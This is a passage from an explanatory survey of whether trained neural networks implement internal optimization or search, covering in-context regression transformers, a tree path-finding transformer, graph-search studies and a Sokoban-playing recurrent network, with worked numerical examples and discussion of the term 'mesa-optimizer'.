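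If the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3, one step of gradient descent from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1 gives $w = 0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1$ and so predicts 3. Linear attention makes the same prediction but need not compute $w$. It can multiply the new input by each old input, which gives scores of 3 and 6, then multiply each old output by its score, add the results and scale the sum by the step size, which gives $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6) = 3$. Someone who searched this layer for a fitted weight might therefore not find one.

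The first layer also updates the example positions, subtracting the current fit's prediction from each $y$ to leave $2 - 1 = 1$ and $4 - 2 = 2$. A second layer with the same weights can then take a second step, which adds $0.1 \times (1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2) \times 3 = 1.5$ and brings the prediction to 4.5. (In the actual construction, the prediction has a minus sign until the end.) Exact least squares gives $w = 10/5 = 2$ and predicts 6, so more layers bring the answer closer to 6.

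### Using outputs to separate algorithms

On this prompt, an answer of 3 suggests one step of gradient descent, 4.5 suggests two steps, and 6 suggests least squares. But other algorithms can give the same answers. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ to the total squared error, gives $w = 10/(5 + \lambda)$, so with $\lambda = 5$ it also predicts 3. A prompt with larger inputs that follows the same rule, such as the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), can distinguish ridge regression from one gradient step. For a new input of 3, ridge regression predicts 4.8, least squares still predicts 6, and one gradient step overshoots to 12. If the model also answers 12, that is better evidence that it behaves like gradient descent than a correct answer they both give, because every good algorithm gets easy prompts right.

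Von Oswald and colleagues used both kinds of evidence. They trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, each with ten numbers as input and one as output. They then built a separate layer by hand to take one gradient step with the best step size, and compared the two on 10,000 new tasks. The layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, and changed with the new input in almost the same way. As the inputs grew beyond the training range, both layers quickly got worse by the same amount.

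Since different algorithms might still produce such similar outputs, they also compared the weights. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones set by hand, and a layer using the average of the two sets performed just as well as either. The claim that this one-layer network learned to perform gradient descent is therefore about as well supported as a claim about a network's algorithm can be, because it rests on matching weights and not just on a probe or similar outputs.

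The match with plain gradient descent does not hold in deeper networks. Trained models with two and five layers did better than two and five gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, shrinking them most along the directions where they vary most. This helps because a step size small enough for those directions is too small for the rest. To match a five-layer model, they had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a degree of shrinking for each layer. Averaging the weights of the two models now made performance worse. Ten numbers are few for such a network, but the match is weaker evidence than it would be if the algorithm had been fixed in advance.

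These experiments also put each $x$ and its $y$ together at one position, which ordinary prompts don't do. In another experiment, which kept them at separate positions, the first layer of a two-layer network learned to copy neighbouring items into one position. The network performed like one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train.

### Learning the algorithm from next-token prediction

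Training on regression prompts directly rewards a model for learning from examples, whereas language models train on text and in-context learning appears as a by-product. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, came closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. The items were lists of numbers, each generated from the one before by a hidden linear rule with some noise added. The rule changed from sequence to sequence, so the model again had to infer it from the earlier items, where every neighbouring pair serves as an example.

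A single linear layer, given neighbouring items already joined, learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with just 16 and lose almost no accuracy. But the resulting formula was convoluted and they could not match it exactly to an optimization algorithm, so they used probes. A linear probe predicted the next item better from later layers than from earlier ones, and better after more of the sequence. They trained a second probe to predict a version of the current item rescaled to make the regression problem easier to solve, much as GD++ rescales inputs. This probe also became more accurate in later layers.

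Standard transformers with softmax gave similar results. Their first layer joined neighbouring items, giving later layers examples to fit. As sequences got longer, the prediction errors of a three-layer and a seven-layer model fell in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of the optimizer that von Oswald and colleagues had derived on paper. The agreement is more impressive because they had tuned that optimizer to predict well, not to imitate the transformers. The probes are weaker evidence, because almost any deep network that predicts well will have better predictions available in its later layers, so identifying the algorithm requires knowing how fast the predictions improve.

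### Least squares, and faster routes to it

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, worked on the same hypothesis in parallel but found that trained transformers matched a different algorithm. They proved that transformers could implement either gradient descent or an exact method that updates the ridge regression solution one example at a time. They then trained standard transformers on prompts of 40 pairs and compared the best one, which had 16 layers, with several textbook methods on inputs of eight numbers. The squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One step of gradient descent matched its predictions considerably less well, as did averaging the outputs of the most similar examples.

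This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many different rules fit the data perfectly. Least squares then conventionally takes the smallest $w$ that fits, and the transformer's answers matched that choice. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the transformer behaved like ridge regression instead, with the penalty that is best on average for that amount of noise. Its behaviour also depended on its size. One step of gradient descent described one-layer models best, though not well. Ridge regression best described models with two to four layers, and least squares best described those with eight or more.

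Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover two quantities from a model whose inputs each had four numbers: the sum of the products of inputs and outputs, and the least-squares weights. In the example above, these would be 10 and 2. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the order in which both of their constructions would compute them. Probes that were small neural networks read both quantities better than linear probes did, so the model does not store them as simply as the constructions do. The probes recovered the sum much less well from a model trained with the same $w$ in every prompt, which had nothing to infer. Akyürek and colleagues called this evidence preliminary. They did not intervene on the encoded weights, so the model may not use them.

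A model that ends up at least squares could have got there in several ways. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the routes. Gradient descent is a first-order method because it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which tells them how far to go. One of these, iterative Newton, gradually improves an estimate of the inverse that appears in the least-squares formula. In the example the inverse is $1/5$, and the method improves an estimate $m$ by

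$$m \leftarrow 2m - 5m^2$$

and predicts $10m \times 3$. If $m$ starts at 0.1, the first two predictions are the same as those of gradient descent, but then the methods separate:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the error with each step. Each Newton step reduces the error by the same factor as all the earlier Newton steps combined, so gradient descent needs eight steps to match Newton's fourth estimate.

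Fu and colleagues tested a 12-layer transformer on prompts of up to 40 examples, each with an input of 20 numbers. To obtain a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new output stage on that layer's activations. They then found how many steps of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, best matched each layer's predictions. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton steps. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers each made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

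In a harder test, the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still performed like 21 steps of Newton's method, as it had on ordinary inputs. This rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, because the network has only 12 layers. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern with another method that uses curvature, and they claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, not necessarily Newton's. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, made larger errors than the transformer and fitted recent examples better than early ones, much like gradient descent that takes one example at a time.

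The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. GD++ already departs from plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) is about a related family of methods that rescale each step. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic iterative Newton and converge as fast. Nobody needs to hold that a deep transformer runs plain gradient descent, and the remaining dispute is partly over which of several nearly equivalent descriptions to prefer. Proving that a transformer could run an algorithm is also easier than showing that a trained one does. For example, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that two layers of linear attention are enough for one Newton step in inverting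 a matrix, but their result is about what a transformer could do with suitable weights.

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the list of tasks and algorithms. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent that compares inputs through a similarity function. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers another kind of classification. Two papers from 2026 return to the simplest regression. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* studies linear attention that computes the answer by a direct formula, as $10/5$ does in the example. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* nevertheless summarizes earlier work as finding that the transformer's solver is basically gradient descent. It describes this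 as natural, because attention multiplies inputs together and gradient descent on a linear regression needs those products. The summary fits the single linear layer well, but not the deeper models that Fu and colleagues studied.

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* cites a 2024 result in which researchers constructed prompts to mislead a regression transformer. The prompts transferred poorly to classical algorithms and even to transformers trained from a different random start. If a transformer ran a textbook algorithm on every input, prompts that misled the transformer should also mislead the algorithm, so all these matches may hold only for prompts like those in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, likewise concludes that in-context learning is algorithmic but that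 the training data shape the algorithm.

### Doubts about pretrained language models

None of this shows that a model trained on ordinary text learns from examples in the same way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights, trained for the purpose or set by hand, make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The regression experiments support only this hypothesis. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do the same for any well-defined task.

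Shen and colleagues tested the second on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it up to eight labelled examples in the prompt, and separately used gradient descent to train it on the same examples. The two procedures changed its outputs differently. For instance, the ten words it gave the highest probability overlapped less between the two procedures than between two runs with the same prompt examples in a different order. The order of the prompt examples also affected the model's answers a good deal, whereas order can't affect gradient descent on a whole set of examples, because it adds up their contributions. Versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time do depend on order, though less than the model did.

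Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with the hand-built construction, in which more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query tables would be zero. LLaMA's tables are much less sparse. This argument is weaker because the construction is not unique. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the tables matter, so a network could take the same step with few zeros in any one table. The comparison of outputs also has a gap. In the small models, gradient descent fits a regression inside the activations and does not change the network's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by training only one weight table in a middle or late layer, but they could not try every part of the network that might serve as the inner model. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

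The best-known positive claim about real language models came from Dai and colleagues, who reported that examples in a prompt change a model's activations much as training on those examples would. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with the same pretrained models and added a control, an untrained network with random weights. One measure compared the changes to the attention layers' outputs, with 1 meaning changes in exactly the same direction. On this measure, the untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. On sentences from film reviews, the untrained network scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the trained network scored higher on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also showed that the original form of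 the first measure could give a score of 0.25 to two unrelated random changes.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a more basic obstacle. When gradient descent trains a whole network, the change to an early layer depends on the layers above it, because the error signal travels backwards. A forward pass has no such signal, so it cannot straightforwardly imitate training of the network running it. When they changed the training procedure to respect this limit, the average score on the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. Their result is strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning mimics ordinary training of the language model itself. Neither this result nor the newer ones on regression and classification tasks settle whether language models fit smaller models inside their activations.

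### Whether to call it mesa-optimization

Von Oswald and colleagues deliberately took the term "mesa-optimizer" from the 2019 paper, and they describe their results as "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs". In a workshop version, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues define mesa-optimization as a learned process that constructs an objective within the forward pass and optimizes it to find a solution. The 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is hard to say where a linear attention layer represents one. In the worked example, $L(w)$ falls to 2.5 after the first step, but nothing in the layer computes that number. The layer performs gradient descent on squared error because its keys copy $x$ and its values copy $y$, so their products give the gradient step. The objective is real in the sense that a different one would need different weights, but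 it exists only in how the weights are arranged.

Some critics conclude that the layer is not an optimizer. They distinguish a program that can differentiate any function from one that computes a particular function, which happens to be the derivative of something. The layer is the second kind. If it were minimizing the sum of absolute errors instead, the first step would depend on whether each prediction was too high or too low, but not by how much, and would give $w = 0.1 \times (1 + 2) = 0.3$ and a prediction of 0.9. No setting in the layer switches it to this objective. The critics say that unless an optimizer has to be able to accept a new objective, even something like Barnett's calculator counts as one.

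This is the strong structural account, and its objection seems right for a single layer, which evaluates a fixed formula in one pass, like a missile that steers by formula. The objection is less convincing for a stack of layers, because each layer improves on the previous estimate by a standard we can state without looking at the network. Defenders of the term also ask how much flexibility the critics want. A transformer might switch between squared and absolute error in response to the prompt, or only after someone edited one parameter, and it is unclear how large the edit can be before the result counts as a different optimizer rather than the same one with a new objective.

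Unlike familiar optimizers such as Flint's program for finding a square root, the stacked construction also does not recover if someone overwrites its estimate. If someone resets the prediction from 3 to 0 after the first layer, the later layers would still add 1.5, then 0.75 and so on, because they calculate their corrections from the unexplained parts stored with the examples. The final answer would then approach 3 instead of 6. The construction also never compares candidate weights, so it does not search in the narrow sense. But it has internal information about how wrong the current fit is, and its output depends on this information in the right way. That is enough for optimization on the strong functional account, and for search in the loose sense.

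Other critics accept the word "optimizer" but deny that the result bears much on safety. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that choose actions by their effects on the world and might pursue the wrong effects. A transformer that minimizes squared error over a list of numbers doesn't choose actions this way, and most functions are harmless to minimize. Defenders of the term reply that the 2019 definition never required an optimizer to pursue effects on the world, and that the gradient descent used in training doesn't pursue them either, though everyone calls it an optimizer. Both the criticism and the reply are sound. The regression models are evidence that training can produce some kind of optimizer, but they give little reason to expect one that makes plans.

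They do provide a harmless example of a learned objective that no longer fits the task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave ordinary regression prompts to transformers trained on sequences. The models improved as they read more examples but did worse than they could have, which von Oswald and colleagues traced to the models still treating every two neighbouring items as an example of the rule. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, such a model would fit the intended pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) but also the accidental pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3). Least squares on all four pairs gives $w = 26/25$ and an answer of 3.12 instead of 6. Training a single separator token to go between the examples reduced the problem considerably.

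## A small transformer that finds paths in trees

The regression transformers have a single objective, fixed by their weights. A network that finds paths is a better place to look for search, because its goal comes from the prompt and programmers normally solve such problems by search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and reconstructed most of its internal computation.

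A tree here is a set of nodes joined by edges, in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The trees in this task have 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists a tree's 15 edges, each with the parent first, and then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. The root may have two children, and the model cannot tell from either edge alone whether the goal lies below it. To choose the first step reliably, the model must therefore work out in one pass how the goal connects to the root.

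The model has six layers, each with one attention head (one set of key, query and value matrices), and 1.2 million weights. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees, with the edges of each listed in random order. It produced the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorized the answers, because the training set contained only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

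### Climbing back from the goal

The trained model works up the tree from the goal, which avoids having to choose a branch at every fork because each node has only one parent. In the first layer, attention copies each parent's label to the position of its child, so that a single position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the final position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In each later layer, the head at the final position finds the edge whose child is the node that the previous layer put there, and copies that edge's parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call this kind of head a deduction head.

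Take a tree with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, F→G and F→H. The root is A and the goal is H.

| Layer | Edge that the head finds | Node copied to the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | H, the goal |
| 2 | F→H | F |
| 3 | C→F | C |
| 4 | A→C | A |

The climb can stop at A, the current node, and the next node on the path is C, just below A. Once the model has written C, a new pass starts from H and climbs through F to C, and the model writes F. The climb never visits B, D or E.

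Brinkmann and colleagues used probes to check that the information is where this account predicts. They scored the probes by F1, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect probe. The score for reading a whole edge from the child's position rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. The score for reading the goal from the position where the model makes its prediction rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

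They then tested what the heads contribute with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 does nothing except write the node two edges above the goal, its output from a different tree should serve just as well, provided that the same node is two edges above the goal there. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped outputs between such trees and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

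$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $L$ is an average prediction error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the error from giving all 35 possible tokens equal probability, $\ln 35 \approx 3.56$. If the intact model had an error of 0.01 and swapping raised it to 0.10, the model would have kept $3.46/3.55$, or 97 per cent, of its performance. The actual figure was close to 100 per cent for paths of up to five edges. This is strong evidence, because anything else the heads conveyed about the original tree would usually have been wrong for the new one.

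### Paths longer than the network is deep

One layer collects the edges and the goal, so the remaining five can climb at most five edges. Many trees with 16 nodes have longer paths. The model handles most of them by climbing from several places at once.

Some tokens in the prompt carry no information that the model still needs, such as commas, or parent labels that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. The model uses their positions as working memory, and Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. Each register starts from some node in the tree and climbs one edge per layer. In the last layers, the final position can add a register's partial path to its own if the two overlap.

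Brinkmann and colleagues show a tree whose goal is nine edges below the root. The nodes on the path can be labeled A to J, from root to goal. Climbing alone would get the final position only as far as E by layer 6. But if a register started from F, then after five layers it would hold F, E, D, C and B, while the final position would hold J, I, H, G and F. Layer 6 could join the two at F, and the model would then have B, the node it needs to write.

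The registers come before the goal in the prompt, and tokens in this model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the registers start climbing without information about the goal. A register's starting node depends mainly on its position. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Presumably many partial paths go unused.

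A probe could read the partial paths from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote the registers with activations from other trees, predictions didn't change for goals up to four edges away and barely changed for goals five edges away, but they got considerably worse for more distant goals. This is what one would expect if the model needs registers only when the goal is too far away for the simple climb alone.

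The registers don't fully explain how the model handles long paths. The last two layers also apply a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's children if they have children of their own. The heads do this by attending to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each attended edge lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. The score of a leaf elsewhere in the tree therefore falls, while the score of a node in the middle stays about the same. The score of a child of the current node isn't lowered, because the heads skip the edge leading to it, but any outgoing edges still raise it. The heuristic works because a long path in a tree of 16 nodes leaves few nodes for side branches, so a wrong turn often leads straight to a leaf. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing test but left intact the contributions of this heuristic and the registers,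 the model kept most of its performance on paths of every length.

The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the training prompts listed them in random order. The model also had only one head per layer, which probably made it more likely to learn a mechanism that people can interpret. The same team trained models with four heads per layer to find paths in more general graphs, and found those models hard to interpret by hand.

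### The argument from limited depth

In 2022, before anyone had analyzed this network, several writers argued that training should rarely produce a search inside a forward pass. NicholasKees and janus pointed out that, among other limits, a forward pass can't use a layer twice. If a search needs to evaluate positions at five stages, the network has to learn the evaluation five times. An algorithm that is short when written with a loop therefore becomes long, and training is less likely to find it.

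A puzzle from an earlier discussion shows how large a feedforward network might have to be to copy a simple loop. Given a number $n$, the task is to find the whole number $k$ below $n^{0.7}$ for which $k^2$ leaves the largest remainder when divided by $n$. A program can do this with a loop of a few lines. If $n$ is $2^{30}$, about a billion, the loop runs roughly two million times, and a feedforward network that copied it would need weights for every iteration. The network could do these checks in parallel, because none depends on another. Climbing a tree seems harder to parallelize, because one has to find a node's parent before looking for its grandparent.

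The researchers who compared a forward pass to a grandmaster's snap judgement predicted, on the same grounds, that even networks trained on problems that people solve with optimizers would not apply the same procedure repeatedly. Their example was the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The standard method, dynamic programming, builds up the best value for each weight step by step, and they expected that a trained network would not rediscover it. Networks can store many overlapping computations in the same neurons, and the researchers thought this favours compressed heuristics over several copies of one clean routine.

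A commenter replied that the overlap supports the opposite conclusion, because a network whose layers can hold so much at once has room to repeat a useful routine in every layer, especially one that helps with many tasks. The commenter also expected the answer to depend on problem size, and thought dynamic programming would likely appear if the network had more layers than the largest weight. One of the researchers still doubted that copies would be an efficient use of space, but was very uncertain and said that finding dynamic programming in a network would change their view considerably.

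Another part of the case for search is the 2019 paper's claim that training tends to favour simple networks, and that a search with a simple objective is a compact substitute for a complicated policy. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* objects that this measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order is very short but extremely slow. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed, so any computation used for search is no longer available for a better policy. The essay suggests that the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

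John Wentworth, one of the people whose claims the essay disputes, replied that its idea of search was too narrow. He defined a search process as one that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a solution. In his view, listing options one by one is only the crudest way to do this, and good searchers put most of their effort into subproblems and analogies. He also argued that many heuristics serve a wide range of goals. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. The essay's author answered that a process that evaluates only a few dozen options isn't much like search, and that Wentworth's definition would count even solving a set of linear equations by elimination. Other commenters objected that the definition seemed to include lookup tables, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only on a small number of problems.

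One commenter and the essay's author also disagreed about what training favours. The commenter argued that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible weights, so a process that starts from random weights is more likely to arrive at them, even if it never measures simplicity. The author doubted that this favours short programs in particular, and thought that gradient descent favours functions that are small by a different, numerical measure. This disagreement leaves the general argument about compression unsettled, but the objection about running time doesn't depend on it.

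### The prediction and the tree network

The tree network is a counterexample to the prediction that trained networks won't repeat a step. For a goal five edges away, layers 2 to 6 each find an edge and copy its parent. Each layer has its own weights, about 200,000 of them, so training had to learn the same routine five times, and that extra burden didn't prevent it from doing so.

The routine needs unusually little computation, though. Attention can easily look up a matching item and copy its neighbour, but it can't easily judge a chess position. The network also has no other task that needs its layers. A language model that used every layer to climb trees would have little capacity left for anything else, and one that skipped some layers would fail on the deepest cases. Someone who accepts the prediction for language models can therefore accept this result without much difficulty. They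 could also argue that finding a parent isn't optimization, although the prediction was about problems that people normally solve with optimizers, including path-finding.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* holds up better, because it makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes. Finding paths in random trees with shuffled edges is another such task. Wrong turns on long paths do tend to end in leaves, and the network learned a heuristic that exploits this regularity.

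### Larger graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They used graphs with directed edges that never form a loop, but a node could have several parents, so tracing a path back from the goal could lead to forks. They measured difficulty by roughly how many steps one must follow from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

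What the models learned depended heavily on the training graphs. Graphs made by joining nodes at random usually require only one or two steps, and a six-layer model trained on 883 million such examples did badly even on problems that required five. When Saparov and colleagues constructed the graphs so that every difficulty up to 20 steps was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help, a model of the same design was almost perfect. A model trained on up to 12 steps also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not at more.

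To find the algorithm, the researchers changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then used patching to determine what information each of these relied on. In the successful models, the position for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it or that can reach it. If one position records that node 1 leads to node 3, and another that node 3 leads to node 5, a layer can merge the sets and record that node 1 leads to node 5. With ideal merging, the range doubles at every layer, so five layers could cover 32 steps instead of five. Because the trained models had layers to spare, they often merged smaller sets than they could have. This helps explain why the model trained on up to 12 steps failed at slightly longer distances.

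This weakens the argument from limited depth more than the tree network does. A network with enough positions can do much of the path-following in parallel instead of one step at a time. Saparov and colleagues cite theoretical work on graph connectivity in which the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically. Six layers were enough for every graph that fitted into their models' input.

Training is the greater obstacle. With eight layers and a fixed number of training examples, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues also varied model size on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Larger models reached a mediocre partial solution sooner, but they were no more likely to go on to learn the task. Letting models write out intermediate steps did not solve the problem either. Three layers were then enough to learn a depth-first search, which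 follows one branch to its end before backing up, for every size of graph tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not produce robust search under standard training. They acknowledge that much larger models, a graded sequence of training tasks or designs that reuse layers might change this. The reservation about size is important because their main models used lists of only 16 numbers in their hidden layers.

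Newer work also finds that the data and the set-up determine which method a transformer learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that transformers learn a proper algorithm for deciding whether nodes are connected, but only from the right data. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) also studies paths in trees, but its model uses written steps in place of depth, writing the route from the goal to the root and then reversing it. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts shortest paths using distances between learned representations of a graph's edges, and contrasts this with the tree network's layer-by-layer climb. Two networks that both find paths may therefore use quite different internal methods.

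### Whether the tree network searches

The network clearly satisfies the strong functional account. Its choice at a fork depends on internal information about what lies below the fork, and causal scrubbing identified that information precisely enough to swap it between trees. If the goal moves to the other side of the tree, the climb reaches the other child of the root and the choice changes accordingly. The network also reasons in the sense used here, since each layer depends on the previous layer's result, and it looks ahead, since it represents later nodes on the path before it writes the first.

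The network has much of the structure that investigators hope to find. Its goal is in a known place, separate from the routine that uses it, and investigators can change it without changing any weights. The linear regression layer had nothing comparable. But the weak structural account also requires alternatives and a process that scores them, and the main routine has neither. Every node has one parent, so the routine climbs the only path available and never compares it with another. The 2019 definition excludes the routine for the same reason.

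Other parts of the network come a little closer to comparing options. The registers produce several partial paths, and the model uses the ones that connect, but nothing ranks them. The network compares options mainly when it has failed to work out the answer. It then uses a fallback heuristic that raises and lowers the scores of possible next nodes without taking into account where the goal is.

The networks that Saparov and colleagues studied are more plausible cases of search in the narrow sense, because a node in their graphs can lead to many nodes other than the goal. A network that stores the set of nodes reachable from each neighbour of the start, and picks a neighbour whose set contains the goal, would have candidates and a test for them, though only a yes-or-no one. However, Saparov and colleagues counted an example as explained when they could trace an unbroken series of merges along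 the path to the goal. That is good evidence of how the network builds the correct path, but it doesn't establish that the network also follows the wrong branches and rejects them.

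## A Sokoban-playing network that forms and revises plans

The tree network rarely has to choose between routes because each node has only one parent. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes through a small maze, a box can often reach a target by several routes, and a bad choice can make the puzzle unsolvable. Since 2019, researchers have tested the behaviour of one type of Sokoban network, read and edited its activations, and then examined its weights. The study of the weights concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment instead of fitting a line to numbers.

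### The game and the network

The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with walls along the edges. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box in a narrow corridor may cut the player off from the rest of the level.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its activations have the same layout as the board, with a list of 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The numbers at the same position in every square's list form a channel, which works like a map of the board. A layer updates each square by combining the activations of that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights called kernels, which are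 the same everywhere on the board.

Most studies examine DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. One forward pass, from receiving the board to choosing a move, therefore performs nine layers of computation with three layers of weights. The network also keeps its activations between moves, so a later pass can continue the computation of an earlier one. The argument from limited depth is therefore weak for this network.

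Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 10 for solving a level, gains 1 whenever a box goes onto a target, loses 1 whenever a box comes off, and loses a small amount for each step. Training adjusts the weights so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. The network isn't given the rules of the game or a planning algorithm. It outputs a move and an estimate of the reward still to come. The estimate is used in training but not to choose the move.

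### The case from behaviour

Many definitions of planning require a system to use a model of its environment to consider possible futures. Guez and colleagues asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They treated planning as a property of behaviour instead. In their view, a planner should cope with a vast range of new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

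The network did well on all of these. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 96 per cent for a large feedforward network and 84 per cent for an agent with built-in simulation of future positions. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When it trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, it did 6.5 per cent worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. That gap was 33.5 per cent for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

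To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network went on processing the same board. The success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A recurrent network whose activations were not laid out like the board showed no such gain. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC(3,3) and measured an improvement of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps. (A later paper from the same group gives 4.7 per cent as the gain from feeding the network the first observation ten times.)

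This benefit rules out a plain lookup table, which would give the same answer after one step or ten. It doesn't establish that the network plans, because most information on the board travels only one square per layer. A network that merely judged how promising each push looked might also judge better with more steps, as information arrived from distant squares.

In the 2024 study, the network solved some levels only when given six extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing such pushes, which can block the other boxes. The network also delays without prompting. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced six idle steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.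 They also replaced circles with the same number of idle steps, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the player then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. So the circles mostly give the network more time to compute, and training must have rewarded them.

These results are nearly all the evidence one could want under the weak functional account, but they don't show what the network computes while the player walks in circles. The levels that benefited from extra time were not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions, which counts against the network using a similar kind of search.

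### Reading and editing the plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, objected that mechanisms other than planning could produce such behaviour. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. This criterion concerns internal states but doesn't require a separate model of the environment or an identifiable planning module, so it is close to the strong functional account.

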